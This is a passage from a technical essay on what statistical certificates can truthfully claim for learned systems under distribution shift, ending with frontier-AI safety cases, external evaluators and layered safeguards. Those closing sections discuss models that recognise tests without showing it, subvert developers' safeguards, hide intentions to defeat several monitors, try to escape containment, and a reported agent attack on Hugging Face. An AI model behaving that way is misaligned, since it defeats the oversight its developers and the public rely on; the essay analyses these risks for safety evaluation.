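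The exponent depends on the direction of transfer. In this example, transferring from T to S would give an exponent of 1. The exponent can be below 1 when the source has more borderline cases than the target. Source labels are then more useful than the same number of target labels, which is a reason to collect difficult films on purpose.

Earlier measures can be far too pessimistic. If the source inputs lie on one sphere and the target inputs on a larger one with the same centre, no input occurs in both, so the density ratio is infinite. But a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the centre makes the same share of mistakes on both spheres, so ρ = 1. The 2006 bound is also too pessimistic when S is uniform between 0 and 2, T is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true cut-off is ½. Half the discrepancy is then ½, so the bound never falls below 50%, even though the target error is at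 most twice the source error.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also proved a lower bound for learners that have n_S labels from the source and n_T from the target. Let d be the VC dimension, and let β_S and β_T measure how clean the labels are, from 0 (no restriction on the noise) to 1 (no noise). For ρ ≥ 1 and d ≥ 9, no learner can guarantee a target excess error of smaller order than

min { (d/n_S)^(1/((2 − β_S)ρ)), (d/n_T)^(1/(2 − β_T)) }.

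More exactly, for any learner, there is a pair of distributions with these parameters on which its error exceeds a constant multiple of this value with probability at least 2%. The first term is the error achievable with source labels alone, and the second is the error achievable with target labels alone. In the worst case, using both data sets therefore reduces the error by at most a constant factor compared with using the better one alone.

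The formula gives an exchange rate between the two kinds of label. The table takes d = 10 and equal noise, and ignores constants.

| Transfer exponent | Target error if the source error is 0.01% | Target labels worth one million source labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1% | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 460 |
| 4 | 10% | 180 |

A learner can reach the optimal rate without knowing ρ by considering only classifiers with low source error and choosing among them by target error. Choosing between a source-trained and a target-trained classifier by their scores on a few held-out target films can be much worse, because the noise in those scores may exceed the error achievable with the source data.

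A learner can do better than the worst-case rate on particular pairs of distributions. *Help Me Help You* (2024) identifies situations in which the source and target data contain complementary information and a learner that uses both improves faster than it would with either alone. For example, the source films might be enough to learn the rule for adults, with a few target films enough to learn the rule for infants.

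All this assumes that the best classifier for the source is also best for the target. If it is worse on T by a, the first term grows by a, and more source data cannot reduce a. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023) proved in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* that this addition is unavoidable. They also studied learners that must choose among several nested classes, such as neural networks of increasing width. The best class depends on how well each one transfers, and the achievable rate can be arbitrarily slower for a learner that doesn't know this than for one that does.

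Verifying ρ requires target labels because its definition involves target errors. Hanneke and Kpotufe define a second exponent that compares how often a classifier disagrees with the best source classifier on S and on T. Unlabelled inputs provide evidence about this exponent, but it describes small disagreements, and a sample of n inputs gives no information about disagreements much rarer than 1/n. Using this exponent to bound the target error again requires that the best source classifier also be best on T.

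### Certificates for a ball around the source

Another approach allows any kind of shift up to a stated size. The *Hellinger distance* between two distributions runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound a classifier's error on every T within Hellinger distance r of S. Their formula, rewritten with angles, is

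err_T ≤ sin²( arcsin √err_S + arccos(1 − r²) ),

for r² ≤ 1 − √err_S. The proof treats the square root of each density as a vector of length 1. The distance r fixes the angle between the vectors for S and T, the source error corresponds to another angle, and in the worst case the two angles add up. No smaller limit would be correct, because T could simply contain more of the films that the classifier gets wrong.

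To compute the certificate, the user runs the classifier on labelled source films, bounds the average and variance of the loss, and puts these bounds into a version of the formula that accounts for sampling error. This works for any classifier and any bounded loss. For a source error of 5%, the limit ignoring sampling error is 8.5% at r = 0.05 and 12.9% at r = 0.1. The next table applies the formula to earlier examples.

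| Example | Source error | Distance r | Certified limit | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, classifier always answers "no pneumonia" | 5% | 0.25 | 30% | 30% |
| Epidemic, classifier looks for the shadow | 7.7% | 0.25 | 35% | 16.2% |
| Infants make up 20% of films | 5% | 0.32 | 40% | 4% or 24% |

The limit in the first row is exact because the films that become more common in the epidemic are exactly those this classifier misreads. The other limits are valid but loose, since they also cover far less favourable shifts of the same size. Weber and colleagues also found a clear gap between measured losses and certified limits when they generated 100,000 random label distributions from image and review data, though every loss stayed within the limits.

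Weber and colleagues found a closer match on coloured digits. Their classifier had learned to rely on colour, and the shift mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If such a classifier is always right on the original digits and always wrong on the swapped ones, the formula gives the exact error for every mixture. The method also produced informative certificates for a large network on ImageNet, which they believe were the first at that scale.

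### Certificates for changed images

The Hellinger distance is at its maximum when S and T do not overlap, even if every target image is a slightly redder copy of a source image. The Wasserstein distance suits this case better because it stays small when each image changes only slightly. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) use it to certify the accuracy of a classifier that randomly alters each image before labelling it, in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*.

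Suppose the alteration adds random colour changes with standard deviation σ. Two images that differ only slightly in colour then lead to nearly the same distribution of altered images, so the classifier is right about equally often on both. Averaging over all images gives

accuracy on T ≥ accuracy on S − erf( ε / (2√2·σ) ),

where ε is the Wasserstein distance and erf is the error function, a standard function related to the bell curve. Doubling the red intensity in every image is a shift of at most 1 on the scale that Kumar and colleagues use. With σ = 10, one of their settings, it costs at most 4 percentage points of accuracy. More noise gives a smaller loss under shift, but it can lower the accuracy on S.

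One method handles changes in hue by rotating the colours of each image by a random angle. Every rotated copy of an image then leads to the same distribution, so no such hue shift can reduce the accuracy. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the certified accuracy is 87.9% for all these shifts. A different randomisation, which keeps only one colour channel, gives a certified accuracy of 87.1% under any change in the balance of red, green and blue.

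Kumar and colleagues compared these limits with measured accuracy under random shifts. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was close to the measured accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on altered images, and for hue shifts the two curves almost coincided. The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of a classifier trained without altered images. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

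The guarantee requires every image to keep its label even as the image changes. Formally, the distance between two cases with different labels is infinite, so T must have exactly the same label frequencies as S. The winter epidemic therefore lies outside every Wasserstein ball of this type, however large. The assumption is reasonable for a new camera with a known colour cast, because the camera does not change what it photographs.

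### Prediction sets for a ball, and the choice of radius

Cauchois and colleagues certify the coverage of prediction sets instead of accuracy. In the version described here, the size of a shift is D, half the average over S of (w − 1)², where w is now the density ratio for an input and its label together. If a set covers a share b of cases under S, its coverage on any T within this distance is at least

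b − √( 2D·b(1 − b) ),

or zero if this is negative. To guarantee 90% coverage, the user therefore raises the conformal threshold until this expression equals 90%. For D = 0.01, that means 93.5% coverage on S. The move from the general hospital to the geriatric clinic has D = 1.125, which requires 99.6%. A user who knew the clinic's age distribution could use weighted conformal prediction instead and would usually get much smaller sets.

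Real shifts of moderate size can reduce the coverage of ordinary prediction sets. Cauchois and colleagues tested these sets on new versions of two image benchmarks, collected by the original procedures. Coverage fell from 95% to 88% for CIFAR-10 and from 90% to 80% for ImageNet. By the formula above, both drops imply that D was at least about 0.05. The researchers' robust sets consistently had higher coverage on the new images and were not substantially larger.

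Cauchois and colleagues set the radius from the source data. One of their procedures picks random directions in the space of inputs, looks along each for a sufficiently large group of cases with poor coverage, and chooses D to restore coverage for most directions. This works if future shifts resemble the variation already present in the source. A hospital that has only treated adults would choose a radius without any information about infants. They call their approach heuristic and describe the "right" level of robustness as perhaps the most glaring open question.

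The certificates from Weber and colleagues and from Kumar and colleagues give a limit for each possible distance, and the user has to decide which distance, or radius, applies. Under covariate shift, the Hellinger distance depends only on the inputs, so one could in principle estimate it from unlabelled films, but Weber and colleagues describe this as largely an open problem for realistic data. Without the covariate shift assumption, the distance also depends on the target labels.

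The worst case within the radius may also be far from the shift that occurs. Cauchois and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.01 in tests on nine tabular data sets. On five of them, the robust sets reached the promised average coverage and ordinary ones did not, even though the measured shifts exceeded the radius, ranging from 0.02 to 3.65. Coverage in those cases was better than the theory guarantees. This is encouraging, but it would not justify certifying the larger radius.

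### Adding a few target labels

A user who can label some films from T needs fewer assumptions. For estimating the error of a finished classifier, a random audit is enough. For training, the labels can be combined with the larger source sample. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, present a method that minimises a weighted average of the errors on the two samples. If every film counts equally, the excess target error is at most of the order of

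√( d / (n_S + n_T) ) + mismatch,

where the mismatch is half the discrepancy plus λ. Training on target labels alone gives √(d/n_T). With d = 10, 100,000 source labels and 1,000 target labels, the first terms are about 1% and 10%, ignoring constants. Adding the source data is therefore worthwhile if the mismatch is well below 10 points.

The learner can estimate the mismatch from the same data and, if the mismatch is too large, drop the source films. It then does no worse, up to constant factors, than it would with the target labels alone. More demanding guarantees need more target labels. One example is the class-by-class audits that Han and colleagues analysed in 2026.

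### Monitoring a deployed model

An audit describes the period in which the films were collected. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed in 2021 to keep labelling cases during use and to raise an alarm when a lower bound on the error in use exceeds an upper bound on the source error plus a stated tolerance. Changes in the inputs that do not increase the error are therefore unlikely to trigger the alarm.

The bounds must all hold simultaneously, because someone who recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after every film will eventually get one that misses the true error, even if nothing has changed. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted failure probability δ among the checks, giving the kth check δ/(k(k + 1)), so the first gets δ/2 and the second δ/6. These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the monitoring lasts. Podkopaev and Ramdas use sharper bounds, but the simple ones show how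 the method behaves.

Suppose the classifier misclassified 5% of 10,000 source films, and the hospital accepts an increase of 2 percentage points. The hospital labels 100 randomly chosen films a month and splits a 5% false-alarm probability equally between the two bounds. The alarm goes off when the lower bound on the error in use passes 8.4%. This happens after the first month if the infants are ill and the observed error is 24%, but takes 43 months if the observed error is 12%.

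This method makes no assumption about how S and T are related, but it requires a random selection of films and correct labels for them. If the hospital learns the diagnosis only of patients who come back, the error among those patients may differ from the overall error. The guarantee limits false alarms, so going the first months without an alarm is weak evidence that the error is acceptable.

### Adjusting prediction sets during use

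*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects prediction sets as the true labels arrive. Let α be the desired miss rate, such as 10%, and let α_t be the miss rate that the method aims for at step t. After each case, the method updates

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the next α_t by 0.9 points and makes the sets larger. A success raises it by 0.1 points.

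For any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses, the average miss rate over n steps differs from α by at most

( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γn).

The proof bounds the sum of the updates to α_t. If α_t falls to zero or below, the method lists every label and cannot miss, so α_t rises. If α_t reaches one or more, the set is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. Therefore, α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The updates sum to the difference between the last and first values of α_t, so their sum is bounded too, and dividing by γn gives the result. For α = α₁ = 10% and γ = 0.01, the bound is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 percentage points after 10,000.

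The guarantee concerns only the long-run average, so, as with ordinary coverage, the method can meet it while failing on a group such as the infants. It could also meet it by alternating between listing every label and listing none. The method also needs the true label of each case, if possible before the next one. This is realistic for forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand but often not for medical diagnoses.

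### What unlabelled data can check

| Assumption or method | Guarantee | Data needed | What unlabelled target data can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with known density ratio | target error with a margin | labelled source data | whether the weighted source inputs match |
| Label shift | new label frequencies and target error | confusion matrix, unlabelled target data | whether the inputs fit a mixture of source classes |
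| Transfer exponent | rate at which target error falls | labelled source data | how often classifiers disagree |
| Hellinger or chi-squared ball | worst-case error or coverage | labelled source data | at most the distance between inputs |
| Wasserstein ball | accuracy of a randomised classifier | labelled source data | at most the distance between inputs |
| Target audit | target error with a margin | random target labels | no check needed |
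| Sequential monitoring | few false alarms | continuing target labels | no check needed |
| Adaptive conformal inference | long-run average coverage | the label of every case | no check needed |

Unlabelled data can refute the assumptions in the first five rows, as the infants' films refute label shift, but they cannot verify the link between source labels and target labels. Reversing every target label would leave the films unchanged, so, as with the agreement line, no check on the films could detect the reversal. Evidence for the link has to come from target labels or from knowledge of how the data arise, such as the fact that a new camera does not change a patient's diagnosis.

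## What can a certificate for a learned system truthfully claim?

Suppose the geriatric clinic wants a certificate for the X-ray classifier that the general hospital uses. A truthful certificate specifies which patients it covers, because the classifier's accuracy depends on the patients. "This classifier is 95% accurate" would therefore not be truthful. The certificate also states its level of confidence, what has to stay the same between the tests and later use, the evidence that it will, and the events that end the certificate's validity.

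### A certificate for the clinic

The clinic picks 1,000 films at random from its patients under 70 and another 1,000 from its older patients. Two radiologists label them without seeing the classifier's answers. The classifier has mislabelled 30 films in the younger group and 120 in the older one. An exact binomial calculation with 97.5% confidence for each group gives upper limits of 4.3% and 14.2% on the error rates, so both limits hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence. The clinic can then issue the following certificate.

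| Clause | Text | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2 mislabels at most 4.3% of films from patients aged 18 to 69 and at most 14.2% of films from older patients. | Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, ruled out useful prediction sets with guaranteed coverage for each individual input, so the limits are averages over groups. |
| Population | Frontal chest films taken at the clinic on its two current scanners from March to May. | By the two-world argument, films from another hospital cannot limit the error here without further assumptions. |
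| Evidence | 2,000 randomly chosen films with radiologists' labels. | Garg and colleagues showed that unlabelled films do not determine the error. |
| Confidence | The procedure gives a wrong limit in at most one audit in twenty. | Any finite sample can be unrepresentative by chance. |
| Assumption | Within each age group, films and diagnoses stay as frequent as they were from March to May. | Ben-David and colleagues showed that similar inputs do not guarantee similar labels. |
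| Support | Scanners and referral rules are unchanged, and radiologists label 100 more random films a month. | No check on the films alone can detect reversed labels. |
| Exclusions | The software refuses patients under 18, going by their recorded age. | Fang and colleagues showed that no detector learns to recognise unfamiliar inputs under all distributions. |
| Rare failures | The certificate makes no claim about kinds of failure that affect fewer than 3 films in 1,000. | The audit has at least a 5% chance of missing them entirely. |
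| Version | Retraining ends the certificate. | Luo and Barber showed that testing one model reveals little about the next. |
| End | The certificate lapses after a year, or earlier if the clinic changes its scanners or referral rules or the monthly labels raise an alarm. | The assumption may stop being true. |

Separate error limits for each age group let the clinic bound its overall error even if its patients' ages change. If 80% of patients are 70 or older, the limit on the overall error is 12.2%, and it is at most 14.2% for any age mix. A certificate that gave only an average error would no longer be valid whenever the age mix changed.

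The clinic can observe every event in the last row. A clause saying that the certificate lapses if the relation between films and diseases changes would be true but useless, because nobody would notice the change without new labels.

The clinic also needs to know about failed audits. Suppose a developer submits twenty classifiers that are all slightly too inaccurate. Each may have a 5% chance of passing by luck, so there can be a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the developer publishes only that result, the stated confidence is misleading. A public register of audits, including the failed ones, would solve this.

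A developer with no labelled films from the clinic can still make a conditional claim. The earlier calculation from 10,000 general-hospital films puts the error at the clinic between 7.8% and 12.6% if the hospital and the clinic differ only in their age mix. The claim is truthful as long as it includes that condition. Certificates for every shift up to a given distance are conditional in the same way.

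### What an operational domain leaves open

Certificates for vehicles and aircraft often describe permitted use by an *operational domain*, a list of conditions such as "dry roads, daylight, below 60 km/h". The list specifies which inputs may occur, but not how often.

One might try to avoid the question of frequencies by promising a low error for every distribution of inputs within the domain. But one of these distributions puts all its weight on the input that the classifier gets wrong most often, so

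max over T on the domain of err_T(h) = max over x in the domain of P(h is wrong at x).

If each input has one correct label, the right-hand side is either 0 or 1, so the promise is true only if the classifier is correct on every input in the domain. Testing cannot establish this when there are more possible inputs than anyone can try. The certifier therefore has to either prove something about every input or state how often different inputs occur.

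*Formal verification* means proving that a property holds for every input. Researchers have done this for small neural networks that advise pilots on how to avoid a collision. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that the underlying problem is NP-complete and puts the practical limit for exact methods at a few thousand neurons. The verifier also needs a formula for what counts as correct. Engineers can write one for two aircraft on a collision course, but nobody can for "pneumonia is visible on this film". A verifier might prove that a slight change in an X-ray's brightness never changes a classifier's answer, but this does not show that the answer is right.

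The alternative is a *usage profile*, which gives the frequency of each condition, such as daytime or night driving. A certifier who does not know the frequencies can give a separate limit for each condition, as the clinic does for each age group. The daytime limit, for example, still depends on daytime scenes in use resembling those in the tests.

A certificate's usage profile can also be implicit. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, certify systems such as controllers from observed movements alone. A typical certificate establishes, with a stated confidence, that from 99% of the states in a safe region the system has at least a 99.9% chance of staying in the region at the next step. The 99% is a share of the region's volume, unless the user chooses another reference distribution. Wu and colleagues argue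 that the certificate can be reapplied at every step, because a state's safety does not depend on how often the system visits it. That is true of each state, but the certificate does not identify the dangerous 1%, and a system could spend half its time there. They acknowledge that no method can guarantee safety along every path of an unknown system.

### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no numerical threshold and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

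According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider's instructions for use must state the accuracy for which the system has been tested, the accuracy users can expect, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. A test on S can establish the tested accuracy, but inferring the expected accuracy from it depends on an assumption about how S and T are related. Neither article explicitly requires the provider to state that assumption or give evidence for it.

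A provider cannot truthfully promise consistent performance under every possible change, but it can promise to measure performance and respond. Article 72 of the Act supports this approach by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. For the X-ray classifier, this data would have to include some correct diagnoses, because a log of films and the classifier's answers would look the same whether the infants were healthy or ill.

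These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The X-ray classifier is a medical device, so the later date applies.

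Aviation is stricter about numbers, with a target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers cannot demonstrate this by running the finished software, so they divide the target among the aircraft's systems and develop the software under the DO-178C standard. The standard demands traceable requirements, reviews and tests, and more of them where a failure would be worse. Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to requirements, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning asks applicants to define an operational domain for each learned component and show that their data cover it.

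ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. It requires developers to search for dangerous situations they have not yet thought of and to keep watching for them after release. This fits the theorems well because no test before release can show that the search is complete.

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device that will change after approval can submit a change plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the likely effects on patients. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. The FDA approves a test for future versions rather than approving whatever the training program produces. The earlier results on testing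 algorithms show why this is sensible, although the tests would gradually become less informative if the plan reused the same test films for every version.

### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl argue that none of the major legal frameworks defines acceptable risk in numbers or provides a way to measure it. They propose that a public authority first sets a maximum failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that a system must tolerate. The developer then uses existing statistical tools to estimate the failure rate:

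1. Draw random images that the system classifies correctly.
2. Disturb each image many times within the permitted range, and record the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these values follow a bell curve, if necessary after a transformation. If they do, use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would pass a set threshold.
4. Average the results over all images and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

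The resulting certificate shares several clauses with the clinic's. It specifies a domain, a failure rate and a confidence level, and it lapses when the system or its domain changes. The authority must also decide in public how much risk is acceptable, before it knows whether the system will pass.

However, the method cannot show with 99% confidence that the automatic braking system in their main example meets its target of at most one failure in a billion hours. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the estimated failure rate were zero for each of them. Processing them at a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. This calculation treats the target as a rate per image, but it is a rate per hour. A camera takes many thousands of images in an hour, so the limit per image would have to be even lower.

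The data cannot confirm the bell curve assumed in step 3 at such low failure rates. Suppose one disturbance in a million causes a failure that the curve does not predict. A thousand random disturbances of an image will miss it 99.9% of the time, and the check for a bell curve will then give the same result as it would without the failure. Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also report that language-model data often failed the check, although the estimates in one such experiment were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. That error is small compared with a failure rate of 5%, but it is 1.7 million times the permitted rate in the braking example.

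Step 1 excludes every image the system already gets wrong. A braking system that misses 5% of pedestrians but gives stable answers on all other images would have a measured failure rate of zero. The certificate therefore concerns the stability of correct answers, so a buyer would need a separate limit on ordinary errors.

Levy and Perl explicitly exclude unfamiliar inputs from their certificate and state that a material change in the environment invalidates it. They rely on a monitor in the car to detect when conditions leave the certified domain and trigger a safe manoeuvre. A rain sensor can do this for heavy rain, but an object unlike anything in the training data would require a learned detector, which is subject to the limits that Fang and colleagues found. The braking example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for it.

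### Safety cases for frontier AI

A *frontier* model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, has no settled usage profile. People may use the same model to write poems, run a company's computers or carry out research, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. Several researchers have therefore proposed *safety cases*, which are common in fields such as nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A statistical certificate can be one piece of evidence in such an argument.

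Like the clinic's certificate, a safety case depends on context. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines a safety case for deployment in a particular setting, so an argument about a chatbot does not cover the same model once it has access to a bank's computers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the view that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

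In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is partly a problem of distribution shift, because evidence about one model supports a claim about a more capable one only if the relevant behaviour carries over, and nobody can test this before the new model exists.

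The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover this stage of training, not deployment. They include tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds of recognition at which work must stop. Such a threshold is useful because test results don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use if it recognises the tests, but a model that recognises a test without showing it would remain below the threshold.

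### Assessors inside the companies

A safety case that a company writes about its own model also needs outside scrutiny. In September 2026, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Evaluators are cautious about what their tests can show. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from the results about settings that were not tested. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that a November paper by Anthropic warned that tests with a single question may not show how a model behaves over a long conversation.

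Some assessments now cover the company instead of one model. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored those models. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company has released a new model, which makes it more like the clinic's monthly audit than a test before sale.

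*Embedded evaluators* work temporarily inside the company they assess. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first, and promised it access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

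In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' safeguards.
- Strong tests do not make it attempt subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
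- The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

Together, these claims make a better argument than test results alone. The claim about strong tests concerns S, and the claim about internal use concerns a target distribution that the company has observed. But a lack of observed attempts is informative only if attempts would have been detected, so the argument depends heavily on the last claim. Even if all four claims are true, they cover internal use up to now, not what the public will do with the model later.

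Restrictions on access can weaken the evidence in a way that one can calculate. Suppose an assessor reads 3,000 random records of a model's actions and finds no attempt at subversion. The limit on the share of records with such attempts is 0.1%. If the company has withheld 1% of the records, the limit for all of them rises to about 1.1%, because every withheld record might contain one. The limit also doubles, to 0.2% of the available records, if the assessor recognises only half of the attempts. This is a realistic concern. After the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July, outside investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts this. (The magazine's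 parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objecting that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with staff the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more people.

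The terms include one safeguard that a truthful certificate needs. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessment report should list such gaps alongside its findings, as the clinic's certificate lists the patients it excludes.

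### Layered safeguards or proofs

Some developers put less weight on any guarantee before deployment. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it learns about safety from gradual deployment, not from theoretical principles alone, and that it uses several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's practices since the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to the public.

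The impossibility results partly support this approach. Monitoring supplies observations from T, which no amount of testing on S can replace. Containment can limit the harm from a failure. Bahadur and Savage's theorem implies that an audit cannot show that average harm is low unless there is a known limit on the harm from a single case. Cutting off a model's internet access is one way to lower that limit.

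Multiplying the miss rates of layered safeguards can understate the risk, however, because the safeguards may fail on the same actions. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same 5% of dangerous actions defeats every safeguard, at least 5% get through, although each safeguard's miss rate is still 10% when tested alone. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found such shared failures in a 1986 experiment with programs written by separate teams. A capable model that looks for ways around its safeguards could make the problem worse. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat. A model that hides its intentions might defeat several monitors at once.

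Learning from deployment also requires the first failures to be noticeable and not catastrophic. People who worry about a single irreversible failure therefore want proofs. In 2024, a group that included David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed building "guaranteed safe" AI from three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Such a proof holds for every input the model allows, so a change in how often those inputs occur cannot invalidate it.

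But the proof guarantees nothing about the real world if its model of the world is wrong, and checking the model also requires observations from T. The specification can be wrong too. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software, working as specified, acted on faulty readings from a single sensor.

Proofs are more promising for the ordinary software around a model. OpenAI tests its containment by having its strongest models try to escape. If they fail, this is evidence about those models, but a later model may find a way out that they missed. A proof that the isolation software never forwards data to the internet would cover every sequence of actions, without assuming anything about how the model behaves. It would still assume that the hardware works as described and that nobody inside the company opens a connection for the model.
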